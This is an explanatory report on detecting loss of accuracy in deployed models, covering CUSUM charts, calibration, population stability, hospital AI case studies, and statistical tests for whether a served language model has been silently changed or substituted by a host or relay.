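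Ashik and colleagues tested whether models can write working code for a changed library once they are told about the change. They collected 270 changes to popular Python libraries, such as SciPy dropping a histogram function in favour of NumPy's, and asked 11 models to write a working example of each new usage. With only a short note about the change, the models tried to follow it 74.6% of the time, and 42.6% of those attempts ran. Full documentation raised the share of attempts that ran to 66.4%. Asking the models to reason first and check their work afterwards added about 11 points.

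These models, which included CodeLlama and GPT-4o mini, were old or small by the standards of late 2026, so current systems probably do better. A coding agent that can run its program also gets an error message when a function no longer exists, but it can more easily miss a deprecated function that still works.

The newest documentation can also be wrong for a programmer whose machine has an older version of the library. *GitChameleon 2.0* (2025), a test of version-specific programming, describes an assistant that failed to compute a Bessel function correctly even though it could search the internet for the right function. The correct code depended on whether the installed version of the PyTorch library included that function.

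## Detecting loss of accuracy during use

How well an operator can detect a loss of accuracy depends mainly on how soon the true outcomes become known, if they ever do. Programmers often learn that an AI assistant's code is out of date because the program won't run, but most errors by deployed models come with no such warning. A bank finds out that it misjudged a borrower only when the borrower defaults, and someone who asks a chatbot a question may never check the answer.

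### When outcomes arrive promptly

If outcomes arrive within days, the operator can calculate the error rate every week. A single bad week may be chance, while a small but lasting rise may never look alarming in any one week. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart deals with both problems by adding up the excess errors:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − μ₀ − k)

Here xₜ is the error rate in week t, μ₀ is the normal rate, and k is an allowance that stops ordinary variation from building up. The sum, S, starts at zero and can't go below it, so a long run of good weeks doesn't hide a later decline. The operator investigates when S passes a chosen threshold, h.

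Suppose a model normally makes errors in 10% of cases, the allowance is 1 percentage point and the threshold is 4 points.

| Week | Error rate | Error rate minus 11% | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 13% | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 12% | 1 | 4 |
| 4 | 13% | 2 | 6 |

The sum equals the threshold in week three and exceeds it in week four, which triggers the alarm, even though none of the four weeks would have looked unusual by itself.

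The right settings depend on the number of cases. With 400 cases a week and a true error rate of 10%, the measured weekly error rate has a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points. By a standard approximation, the settings above would give a false alarm about once every 180 weeks. With only 100 cases a week, the standard deviation is 3 points and a false alarm comes about once every 12 weeks. *XCHART Statement*, in the manual for the statistics program SAS, describes a version that divides each deviation by its standard error, so k and h adjust to the sample size.

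Many models give a probability instead of a yes or no, and an operator can check whether those probabilities are right. A model is calibrated if, among the patients to whom it gives a 20% risk, about 20% have the outcome. The usual check fits a line to the log odds, where the odds of a probability p are p/(1 − p):

log odds of the outcome = a + b × log odds of the prediction

A calibrated model has an intercept a of 0 and a slope b of 1. If the slope is 1 and the intercept is negative, the predictions are too high. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme. For example, with an intercept of 0 and a slope of 0.7, patients with a predicted risk of 80% have an actual risk of about 73%, and those with a predicted risk of 10% have an actual risk of about 18%.

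Calibration can fail while the model still ranks patients well. Suppose a new treatment halves every patient's odds of dying. The patients stay in the same order, so the area under the curve may not change. But a hospital that intervenes when predicted risk exceeds 15% would now intervene on patients whose real risk is as low as 8%. The veterans' risk score had a similar problem.

### Late outcomes, and outcomes the model has altered

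Lenders have to wait much longer to check a model's predictions. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (Du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) describes a business that takes on 100 customers with an average 5% chance of default over the next 12 months. The business can compare the prediction with the result only at the end of the year. Even then, 100 customers are too few to judge the prediction with confidence, because chance alone could easily produce from one to nine defaults.

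*Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) gives the delay as 30 to 180 days for card fraud and 12 to 36 months for consumer credit. Reports of suspected money laundering can take years to resolve. A CUSUM chart still works with late outcomes, but its alarms are late too. If outcomes took 90 days to arrive, the alarm in the example above would come in about week 17 instead of week 4.

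Acting on a prediction can also change the outcome. *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) gives the example of an early-warning score that prompts earlier treatment. Suppose the model correctly predicts that 1,000 patients each have a 30% risk of deteriorating, and the treatment that follows halves the risk. About 150 patients deteriorate instead of 300, so an auditor might conclude that the model overestimates risk by a factor of two. If engineers then recalibrated the model to predict 15%, doctors might stop treating these patients, and the risk would return to 30%.

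Lenders have a similar problem with missing outcomes. A bank never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, so it can measure errors only among the people it approved. To find out, it could approve a few applicants at random whom it would normally refuse, but it would lose money on some of those loans. A hospital could withhold the score for a random group of patients, but that is hard to justify once doctors believe the score helps.

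### Comparing new inputs with old ones

While they wait for outcomes, operators can check whether the inputs still look like those in the training data. Statisticians do this with two-sample tests, which estimate how likely a difference at least as large as the observed one would be if nothing had changed. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists tests for different purposes. Welch's t-test compares averages, Levene's test compares how spread out the values are, and the Anderson–Darling test is good at finding changes among rare, extreme values. Maximum mean discrepancy can compare data with many variables, such as images.

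The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is a common general-purpose test. For each value v, it compares the share of old cases below v with the share of new cases below v, and takes the largest gap. With 500 old and 500 new cases, a gap of about 8.6 percentage points is significant at the 5% level. With 500,000 of each, a gap of about 0.3 points is enough. Companies with this much data can therefore get a significant result from a change too small to matter. Solozobov cites a study of deployed supply-chain models in which every such test was highly significant but none of the changes was important in practice.

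Banks more often use the population stability index (PSI), which measures the size of a change. An analyst divides customers into groups, for example by income, and calculates

PSI = Σ (Pⱼ − qⱼ) ln(Pⱼ / qⱼ)

where qⱼ is the share of customers in group j when the bank built the model and Pⱼ is the share now. Suppose the low, middle and high income groups had 20%, 50% and 30% of customers and now have 30%, 50% and 20%. Then

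PSI = 0.1 × ln(1.5) + 0 + (−0.1) × ln(0.667) = 0.08.

By a common rule of thumb, a PSI below 0.1 means little change and one above 0.25 means a large change, so this shift would count as minor. Others use a single cut-off of 0.2. Du Pisanie and colleagues note that such rules are hard to justify statistically. For instance, the cut-offs are the same for every sample size. When nothing has changed, a PSI calculated over ten groups averages about 0.1 with 90 new customers and almost zero with 100,000.

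A high PSI also doesn't show what caused the shift. Du Pisanie and colleagues imagine a model that treats several recent credit enquiries as a sign of risk. A new lender enters the market and checks everyone's credit for a marketing campaign, which adds one enquiry to every record. The PSI rises and people's scores get worse, although nobody has become more likely to default. An analyst who watches only the average score can also miss a change in the mix of customers, because shifts in two inputs can cancel out and leave the average the same.

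### Estimating accuracy from the model's confidence

Another approach estimates accuracy from the probabilities a model gives its own answers. If a model were perfectly calibrated, its average confidence would equal its accuracy, so the estimate would not require the true outcomes. But modern neural networks are often overconfident, and they tend to stay overconfident on unfamiliar data.

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) presents Average Thresholded Confidence, a method that estimates a model's accuracy on new, unlabelled cases without needing its confidence figures to be correct. Suppose a model gets 80% of a labelled validation set right. The engineer finds the confidence level that 80% of the validation cases exceed, say 0.7. If only 72% of new cases exceed 0.7, the estimated accuracy is 72%. On a range of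 image and text datasets, the estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods.

A single threshold works less well when some answers are much more common than others. A model given mostly images of healthy skin tends to be overconfident when it answers "healthy" and underconfident when it answers "cancer". *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) therefore adjusts the confidence separately for each answer. This also makes it possible to estimate how many cancers the model catches, which overall accuracy can hide. In tests on ordinary and medical images, the method reduced the estimation error by 43% for real-world classification tasks. The paper concentrates on changes in how the images were made, such as a different scanner, where the correct answer for a given patient stays the same.

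Disagreement between models is a third source of information. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) describes an alarm based on how much predictive models disagree about new cases. The method is meant to ignore harmless changes in the inputs, and it gave few false alarms for such changes in tests that included a large set of hospital records.

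### Changes that no such method can detect

All these methods use only the inputs and what models compute from them, so they cannot detect a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes if the inputs stay the same.

Suppose a bank has 1,000 applicants, half with low incomes and half with high incomes. In the training data, 20% of the low-income group and 5% of the high-income group defaulted. The bank approves anyone with a predicted risk below 10%, so it lends to the 500 high earners and expects 25 defaults. Then an industry that employs many high earners collapses. The next 1,000 applicants have the same incomes as before, but 25% of the high earners default, which is 125 borrowers instead of 25. The PSI is zero because the incomes haven't changed, the model gives the same scores with the same confidence, and the predictions of any other models given the same data differ as often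 as before.

Solozobov, an independent researcher, demonstrated this on 1.37 million Lending Club loans. Changing the borrowers' data made measures such as the PSI rise sharply, but changing only the relation between the data and defaults produced exactly zero change in all four monitors in every period. This result follows from the arithmetic of the monitors. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) makes the same point and adds that a changed relation can be noticed if the inputs change with it.

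Even when the inputs do change, they may not show whether accuracy rose or fell. Suppose a simple model diagnoses flu in everyone with a cough. Originally 20% of a clinic's patients have flu. Of those with flu, 90% cough, and of the rest, 30% cough. The model is right 74% of the time, and 42% of patients have a cough. Later, 60% do. There are at least two possible explanations:

- More people with coughs are coming to the clinic, but a patient with a cough is no more likely to have flu than before. The model's accuracy has fallen to 64%.
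- Flu has become more common and now affects half the patients. The model's accuracy has risen to 80%.

The inputs are identical in both cases, so the operator cannot work out from them which case is true. Garg and colleagues proved more generally that, without restrictions on the model, an operator can work out its accuracy on new data only if the old data, the new inputs and some assumption about the change together determine the new relation between inputs and outcomes.

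Operators can avoid relying on such assumptions by finding out some true outcomes sooner. A bank's fraud team could investigate 400 randomly chosen payments and measure an error rate of 10% to within about 3 percentage points. *Incremental Uncertainty-aware Performance Monitoring with Active Labeling Intervention* (2025) combines the two approaches. Its method estimates accuracy as the data gradually change, and operators obtain true outcomes when the estimate becomes too uncertain.

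### False alarms from repeated tests

A test at the 5% level gives a false alarm one time in 20 when nothing has changed. An operator who runs one independent test a week has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. A hospital that runs 100 tests at once, for different inputs and groups of patients, should expect about five false alarms.

The simplest correction divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests, but this makes real changes harder to detect. Dolin and colleagues instead recommend methods that limit the expected share of alarms that are false and remain valid however often the operator checks. They also suggest testing separately for a change in the data and for a loss of performance larger than a tolerance chosen in advance. A detectable change in patients' ages then needs no response unless the model's performance has also fallen by more than that tolerance.

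A trial in the UK's National Health Service shows why the number of tests matters. Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, ran stored chest X-rays through two commercial AI products to simulate live monitoring. They had no true diagnoses to compare with the products' answers. For each type of finding, a CUSUM chart tracked whether a product reported it more or less often than expected given the patients' age and sex. The researchers set each chart's chance of a false alarm to about 5%.

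On 898 X-rays from one hospital group, four findings set off alarms, including masses in the middle of the chest and calcium in the aorta. The researchers ran charts for every finding, for both products and in both directions, and did not correct for the number of tests, so they warn that some alarms may be due to chance. They also flagged 78 images as unusual, mostly because of poor positioning, implants or artefacts. But they set the cut-off just above the 90th percentile for the same images, so the method would have flagged nearly a tenth of almost any collection.

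The monitoring platform kept raw data for only 30 days, and the researchers lost the second hospital group's data because they extracted it too late. An operator investigating a slow decline would have the same problem. (Several of the authors work for Newton's Tree, the company that makes the platform.)

### Four hospital systems that nobody changed

Kopanitsa's study, published in July 2026, followed four AI systems at one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months each. Nobody changed the models, their inputs or their decision thresholds during that time. The systems made between 68,000 and 1.24 million predictions each. This table compares their results in validation, before deployment, with the first six months of use and the period after that:

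| System | Wait for outcomes | Area under the curve | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: deterioration on wards | 1–3 days | 0.82 → 0.81 → 0.78 | 1.01 → 0.88 → 0.71 |
| B: sepsis | 3–14 days | 0.80 → 0.79 → 0.75 | 0.99 → 0.86 → 0.69 |
| C: diagnosis in clinics | 2–8 weeks | 0.84 → 0.83 → 0.82 | 1.02 → 0.93 → 0.85 |
| D: risk from scans | 7–30 days | 0.86 → 0.83 → 0.79 | 1.03 → 0.95 → 0.89 |

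In systems A and B, calibration had clearly worsened within six months, while discrimination (the ability to rank patients) had barely changed. Someone who monitored only the area under the curve would have noticed the decline later. By the end, system A's intercept was −0.36. If that intercept and the slope of 0.71 came from a single fit, patients whose predicted risk was 80% had an actual risk of about 65%.

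Kopanitsa concludes that calibration drifted first across the systems, but the evidence from system D is weaker. Its area under the curve fell by 0.03 in the first six months, while the uncertainty range for its calibration slope still included 1. Across the systems, the slope fell by an average of 0.11 in that period and the area under the curve by 0.02. The two measures are on different scales, so the larger fall in slope doesn't by itself show a larger problem.

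Missing and late inputs also became more common as calibration got worse. In systems A and B, the main gaps were in recent vital signs, pending laboratory results and unfinished notes. A hospital can count such gaps without waiting for outcomes. The table below shows how strongly each factor was associated with the calibration slope, on a standardised scale where 0 means no association and a negative number means that the slope tended to be lower when there was more of the factor.

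| Factor | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing inputs | −0.42 | −0.38 | −0.24 | −0.21 |
| Late data | −0.35 | −0.27 | −0.08 | −0.23 |
| Changes in which inputs were available | −0.22 | −0.34 | −0.19 | −0.37 |
| Changes in patient demographics | −0.05 | −0.04 | −0.03 | −0.06 |

The associations with demographics and the association with late data in system C were all too weak to distinguish from zero. Patients' backgrounds therefore seem to have mattered less than how the hospital recorded and delivered its data. This only partly fits the veterans' study, where a lower outcome rate accounted for most of the loss of precision.

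The study can't show that missing data caused the decline. Two things that both get gradually worse over 18 months will be correlated even if they are unrelated, although Kopanitsa's combined analysis of all four systems adjusted for a time trend. Kopanitsa reports that the changes in data came before the loss of calibration or alongside it, and they would give an early warning only if they came before. All four systems belong to one organisation and are anonymous, so outsiders can't check the results against other hospitals that use the same products. Kopanitsa warns against treating the effect sizes as universal. Still, counting missing inputs takes little effort, and a rise is worth investigating whether or not the model has lost accuracy yet.

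### Monitoring language models

A language model's answers are harder to score than predictions of death or loan default. Many questions have no single right answer, and users rarely report what happened next. Operators therefore combine several kinds of evidence.

One way to detect loss of accuracy is to run a fixed set of test tasks regularly on the live service. The tasks should go through the same system prompt, tools, filters and servers as users' requests, because testing the model snapshot alone would miss faults in the rest of the system. They should also resemble real use, including sessions left idle for a long time, where one of Claude Code's faults appeared. However, a fixed test can't detect changes in the world. For example, if the answer key still names last year's chief executive, an outdated model that gives the same name will be marked correct.

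Operators can also have people or another AI model grade the answers in a random sample of real conversations. The sample reflects what users currently ask, but a fall in the average grade may only mean that they have started asking harder questions. If the score on the fixed test falls too, the served system has probably changed. If it doesn't, the operator should first check whether users' questions or the right answers have changed.

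Human grading is slow and expensive, so many operators have a model grade most answers and people check a sample. The grading model's mistakes make changes in accuracy harder to see. Suppose it accepts 90% of good answers but also 20% of bad ones. If the true share of good answers falls from 80% to 77%, the share it accepts falls from 76% to 73.9%, so a 3-point decline looks like 2.1 points. The grading model also needs to stay the same, because an update from its provider may change the scores even when the answers haven't changed.

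Users' ratings are easy to collect but unrepresentative. Attendees at the workshops that Rao and colleagues held for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) said that people tend to ignore pop-up surveys unless they are unhappy.

Reading conversations may also violate users' privacy. Anthropic's Clio tool is designed to avoid this by having a model summarise conversations, grouping similar summaries and showing analysts only descriptions of the groups. An operator could use such summaries to notice that many people have begun asking about a new tax rule, then add questions about it to the fixed test. Rao and colleagues note several limits that Clio's developers also describe. The summaries can't establish what a user intended, patterns on one service may not apply to another, and more detail means less privacy. Rare faults are especially easy to miss in summaries of large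 groups.

### How many tasks a test needs

Small test sets can miss a decline that users would notice. Suppose an older version of a service completes 80% of tasks and a new one completes 77%. For a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the fall, the number of tasks needed for each version is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.77 × 0.23) / 0.03² ≈ 2,900.

The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% false-alarm rate and the 80% chance of detection. The formula divides by the square of the difference in accuracy, so smaller declines take far more tasks to detect. Detecting a fall from 80% to 70% takes about 290 tasks per version, while detecting a fall to 79% takes about 25,600. With the imperfect grader described above, detecting the 3-point fall would take about 6,700 tasks instead of 2,900.

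The tasks must be independent. Running 100 tasks 29 times each gives 2,900 results, but it mostly measures performance on those 100 tasks more precisely. Giving both versions the same tasks can reduce the number needed, because the operator then compares only the tasks where the results differ. If only the old version completes 6% of the tasks and only the new version completes another 3%, about 780 tasks are enough to detect the drop of 3 percentage points. The reduction is smaller when random sampling makes the answers vary a lot.

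Even a large test may miss a fault that affects few requests. Anthropic's routing fault at first misdirected 0.8% of requests. If all of those had failed, a score of 80% would have dropped by only 0.64 points, and detecting that drop would have taken about 62,000 tasks per version. Error logs and comparisons between servers are better suited to finding such faults than an average score is.

### What NIST found missing

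Rao and colleagues' March 2026 report covers a broad range of practical obstacles. In April and May 2025, they held three workshops with 33 federal staff, 26 outside experts and 157 members of a NIST consortium. Two reviewers sorted the attendees' comments and excerpts from 87 papers into themes. Because the organisers invited the attendees of the two smaller workshops and found many of the papers by following citations, the results show which problems specialists raise but are weak evidence of how common each problem is.

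Attendees lacked basic materials for the methods above, such as good sets of correct answers to test against, agreed baselines, and thresholds for deciding when a change needs a response. They were often unsure what to measure. One said that people in the field ignore the uncertainty in their monitoring results. Some harms appear only after long observation, so detecting them requires operators to keep more records for longer.

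The information needed to detect a loss of accuracy is also scattered. A developer may not know how a business customer uses its model, and the customer can't inspect the model's inner workings. Logs are spread over many machines and companies, and privacy law or contracts may prevent firms from sharing them. When a developer releases a model's weights, there may be no central organisation able to monitor their use. Companies also have reasons to avoid monitoring, since it costs money and may reveal faults they would have to disclose.

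Medical regulators have pressed for monitoring for years, but a review cited by Dolin and colleagues found that only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for monitoring after deployment. Workshop attendees also said that it was often unclear how to respond to an anomaly or who should do so. Kopanitsa recommends deciding this before deployment, so that each kind of alarm leads to a specific response, such as an investigation, recalibration or temporary suspension of the model.

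## Checking from outside whether a served model has changed

A customer who calls a model over the internet sees only its replies, not the server logs that an operator can search for the cause of a decline. The customer may still need to know about a silent change, which the provider makes without announcing it or changing the version name. A developer's software may depend on the old behaviour, and a regulator may have approved the system as it stood on a particular day.

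Statisticians treat the problem as a comparison of two distributions. For any prompt, a served system assigns a probability to every possible reply. The tester wants to know whether these probabilities are the same for a reference system (P) and the system under test (Q) on a chosen set of prompts. If the reference is a published set of weights on the tester's own machine, the comparison checks whether a host serves the model it advertises. If the reference is the same endpoint a month ago (an endpoint is the network address at which a provider serves a named model), the comparison checks for change over time.

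The tester has only samples from P and Q, and the number of possible replies is enormous. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, so there are about 10²⁵⁵ possible replies of 50 tokens.

### Why single replies and benchmarks fall short

Comparing one reply with an earlier one can't show whether the model has changed, because rounding and batching can change a reply even at temperature zero. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, sent 100 prompts to several hosts with greedy decoding and compared the replies with those from their own copies of the models. The replies never matched exactly. Asking a model to identify itself is also unreliable. The models they tested usually gave their family and developer, but answered questions about their size or quantization correctly less than 5% of the time. A host can also put a false name in the system prompt.

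Benchmarks average over many questions, but running them repeatedly is expensive. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes DailyBench, which tested five models four times a day. Its developer stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. Benchmark scores may also barely change when a host quantizes a model. Cai and colleagues found that Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and an 8-bit version scored 77.8%. The 8-bit version scored higher than the original on the science questions of GPQA Diamond.

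*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) is the best-known benchmark comparison over time. The researchers asked GPT-4 whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime. The March 2023 version answered 84.0% correctly and the June version 51.1%. OpenAI had labelled these as different versions, so the study compared two known snapshots rather than detecting a silent change.

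The drop is also easy to misread as a loss of mathematical ability. Half the numbers were prime, and the June version called nearly all the numbers composite, which scores about 50% regardless of ability. It had stopped working through the steps, although the prompt asked it to, and its average reply shrank from 638 characters to four. On the same questions, GPT-3.5 improved from 49.6% to 76.2%.

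### Model equality testing

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, measure how far apart two sets of replies are. They give a pair of replies one point for every position at which both have the same token. They then compare pairs from the same set with pairs from different sets:

distance = (average score within P) + (average score within Q) − 2 × (average score between P and Q)

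This is a form of maximum mean discrepancy, one of the two-sample tests that operators use on a model's inputs. Suppose each reply is a single word. System P outputs "cat" half the time and "dog" half the time, while system Q always outputs "cat". Two replies from P match half the time, two from Q always match, and a reply from P matches one from Q half the time. The distance is 0.5 + 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.5. If Q behaved like P, the distance would be 0.5 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.

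With a limited number of replies, the measured distance will rarely be exactly zero, even if nothing has changed. A permutation test shows how large it can get by chance. The software pools all the replies, shuffles them into two new groups, recalculates the distance, and repeats this about 1,000 times. If 2% of the shuffles give a distance at least as large as the original distance, the difference is significant at the 5% level.

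Gao and colleagues tested for changes using 25 prompts that asked the model to continue a Wikipedia passage, with an average of ten replies to each. The test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting changes such as quantization or a watermark (a hidden pattern in word choice that lets a provider recognise its own text). It nearly always detected a swap to a different model, but the chance was about 75% for some closely related Llama models. It also detected further training on computer code more than half the time, although the prompts had nothing to do with code.

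In summer 2024 they tested 31 endpoints at nine companies that served Meta's Llama models, for less than $1 per audit. Eleven endpoints differed from the weights Meta had published, whether the researchers ran those weights in 32-bit or 16-bit precision. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, and its version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Perplexity's replies were less varied than they should have been, so altered sampling settings are one possible explanation. (Liang is a co-founder of Together AI, whose endpoints passed every test. The paper discloses this.)

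A host can defeat the test by using a different model for only some of the replies. When Cai and colleagues drew 20% of the replies from a quantized model, the test did no better than chance.

### Logprob tracking

Tests that use only text ignore the next-token probabilities behind it. Some providers return the logarithms of the largest ones, known as logprobs. Chauvin and colleagues send the single letter "x", ask for one token in reply, and record the 5 to 20 logprobs that come with it. They repeat this in two periods and average each token's logprob within each period. The test statistic is the average difference:

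S = (1/n) Σ |āᵢ⁽¹⁾ − āᵢ⁽²⁾|

Here n is the number of different tokens in the lists, and āᵢ⁽¹⁾ and āᵢ⁽²⁾ are token i's average logprobs in the two periods. If a token is missing from one list, the software uses the lowest logprob in that list, because the missing token's true logprob can't be higher. Suppose two tokens average −0.40 and −1.50 in the first period and −0.55 and −1.30 in the second. Then S = (0.15 + 0.20)/2 = 0.175. Logprobs vary a little between identical requests, so a permutation test again shows whether a difference of this size could be chance.

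The researchers tried the method on five open-weight models and 290 altered copies, which they made by training the models further, adding noise to the weights or deleting some of them. They scored each method by its area under the curve (AUC), which here is the chance that comparing an altered copy with the original gives a larger statistic than comparing the original with itself. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

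| Method | AUC | Cost of hourly sampling for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Logprob tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| 100 algebra questions from MMLU | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 0.670 | $146 |

The costs assume GPT-4.1's prices. The uncertainty ranges of the top two scores overlap, so the clearest advantage over the algebra questions is the lower price. Judging by the token counts in the study, $0.14 pays for one request an hour. Each comparison used ten requests from each side, so a tester on that budget would need several hours to collect enough new data.

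Logprob tracking was also far more sensitive to some changes. It reliably detected the deletion of one weight in 1,024, whereas the algebra questions detected deletion only at one weight in 16, and model equality testing only at half the weights. All three methods had more trouble detecting LoRA training, which changed the weights much less than ordinary training did.

Chauvin and colleagues then checked 189 endpoints from ten providers hourly for more than four months. They compared each 24 hours of data with the next, and raised an alarm only if S exceeded 1.0 and was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They found 37 suspected changes, including 34 on open-weight models and none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints.

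Companies that host open-weight models had most of the suspected changes, partly because they had most of the endpoints. The study's table of observation times suggests that they also made changes more often, with 34 suspected changes in 31.5 endpoint-years, or about 1.1 a year for each endpoint. OpenAI, xAI and Microsoft's Azure together had three in 11.3 endpoint-years, or about 0.3 a year. The strict threshold would miss small changes, so the result for OpenAI doesn't rule them out.

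The researchers asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

Logprob tracking works only where providers return logprobs, as 23% of the endpoints that responded on the reseller OpenRouter did. Providers can also make it more expensive. On 24 September 2025, for example, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens from its GPT-4.1 models when accessed through OpenRouter.

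### Border inputs

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to get similar sensitivity from text alone. The method is to find border inputs, which are prompts where two or more tokens tie, or nearly tie, for the highest logit. A tiny change to the model can break such a tie.

Low temperature magnifies the effect. Suppose two tokens have probabilities p and 1 − p, and a small change to the weights moves the gap between their logits by δ. For these two tokens, the researchers' general result reduces to

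(signal / noise)² = (δ/T)² × p(1 − p),

where T is the temperature. If the tokens tie, p is ½ at every temperature, so the ratio grows without limit as T approaches zero. If one token leads, p(1 − p) shrinks faster than T² does, so the ratio falls to zero and a small change becomes undetectable.

For example, if a change to the model moves the logits of two tied tokens 0.02 apart, the split between them at a temperature of 1 goes from 50:50 to 50.5:49.5, which would take many thousands of replies to notice. At a temperature of 0.01, it goes to 88:12. If one token's logit had already been higher by 1, the model would choose that token practically every time at the low temperature, both before and after the change.

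Rounding makes ties common, and small variations between requests can change the outcome of a near-tie. This makes border inputs easy to find. The software sends very short random prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeps those that produce more than one answer. It then samples each one 50 times as a reference. To check for a change, it sends five border inputs three times each and compares the answers with the reference.

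A single border input isn't enough, because if two tokens are equally likely, it will give three identical answers in a row by chance a quarter of the time. All five prompts would give three identical answers by chance in only about one in 1,000 checks.

The researchers searched for border inputs on 131 commercial endpoints, covering 78 models and 34 providers. They found at least one on 73% of the endpoints after trying 1,000 prompts on each. The share rose to 78% when they tried 2,000 prompts and included endpoints that always reason before answering. The method failed on two endpoints at Amazon Bedrock, which hid the model's reasoning and therefore the first token. A border input for one model is rarely one for another, so a tester has to search again for each endpoint.

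On altered copies of nine open-weight models, the method reached an AUC of 0.9, with hourly checks costing $2.20 a year. The best alternative that used only text reached 0.88 and cost $67 a year. These scores aren't directly comparable with those in the table above, because the models and the range of alterations differed.

The researchers monitored a separate set of 53 live endpoints once a day for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One matches an entry in Together AI's public changelog, which says that on 29 January 2026 the company redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral 3 14B, a different and larger model. A customer who hadn't read the changelog would have kept requesting the old model and receiving the new one. This match confirms that the method can detect a complete swap in live use, but not that it can detect subtle changes.

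### Relays and resellers

Substitution is a particular worry with relays, companies that pass customers' requests on to other companies' models, because a relay can charge for an expensive model and use a cheap one. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues studied "shadow APIs" in *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026). These are unofficial relays that sell access to models such as GPT-5 in places where the developer doesn't offer it. They identified 17 of these services in the code behind 187 research papers.

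They audited 24 endpoints at three of the services with LLMmap, a method that sends a few specially written prompts and uses a trained classifier to name the model whose replies are most similar. Eleven endpoints appeared to be running a different model from the one advertised. Two advertised as GPT-5 looked more like GLM-4 9B, a small open-weight model. In a trial with known models, LLMmap wrongly flagged 3% of endpoints that were running the advertised model and missed 5% of those running a substitute.

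Not all 11 cases look like fraud. One endpoint advertised as GPT-5 mini matched the more expensive GPT-5, and another advertised as GPT-4o mini matched GPT-4o. A relay operator trying to save money would have no reason to do this, so the classifier may have been wrong. Conversely, all three services' versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash matched the advertised model, but they answered only about 37% of a set of medical exam questions correctly, compared with 83.8% for Google's own service. Zhang and colleagues could not establish why. The services may have run the right model with the wrong settings, which a test of identity alone would not detect.

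A cheaper test appeared in October 2026. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, use five prompts that ask the model to choose from a short list, such as letters, numbers or colours. Models have favourites even when asked to choose at random, and the favourites differ between models. The tester sends each prompt 50 times and uses a chi-squared test to compare the counts with 1,000 stored answers from the official service. This gives a p-value pⱼ for each prompt, and the method combines the five with

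C = (1/5) Σ tan[π(½ − pⱼ)], combined p-value = ½ − arctan(C)/π.

The tangent makes very small p-values count heavily. If four prompts give p = 0.5 and one gives 0.001, C is about 64 and the combined p-value is 0.005. One prompt with a very small p-value is therefore enough to detect a change, even if the other four don't distinguish the two models.

The researchers tested 16 models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, in all 240 combinations of advertised and substitute model. For the four advertised models they examined most closely, the test was correct more than 99.5% of the time. Each audit of 250 requests cost between $0.003 and $0.048. The stored reference, which the tester can reuse, cost up to $0.96 more to build.

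The same counts can show what share of requests a relay diverts. Suppose the advertised model picks the number 7 in 60% of its answers and the substitute in 20%. If 50% of the relay's answers are 7, it is probably diverting a quarter of the requests. In simulations with 50 answers per prompt, the typical error in the estimated share was about six percentage points when the relay diverted half the requests.

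The test's main weakness is false alarms, which it often raised when the researchers kept the same model and changed only its instructions or settings. Telling DeepSeek Flash to answer in lowercase or in a fixed data format triggered an alarm at least 99% of the time. Claude Sonnet 5.5 was more stable, passing at least 69% of the time after minor changes. A relay that adds a harmless system prompt could therefore look dishonest. *CertClaim* (2026) makes the same objection to most earlier tests, which compare a service with a single reference configuration.

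*API-TAIL* (2026) looks for evidence that depends less on settings by calculating how improbable each reply is under the advertised model. A new temperature or system prompt shifts the scores of all the replies together, while a substitute model writes individual replies that remain improbable under the advertised model at every temperature. The method requires access to the advertised model's probabilities, so it suits open-weight models best.

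In *AgentProv*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) test models that act as agents by offering them several tools that do the same job and counting how often they choose each one. The method detected the substitute in all 630 pairs of models, but wrongly flagged 7% of honest services that had added a system prompt. *CertClaim* points out that such a prompt may change a model's choice of tools too.

### Interpreting an alarm

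Only one of the 45 suspected changes in the two live monitoring studies clearly matches a provider's public record. Nobody can calculate how many of the alarms were false, or how many changes the methods missed, without knowing what happened at the other endpoints.

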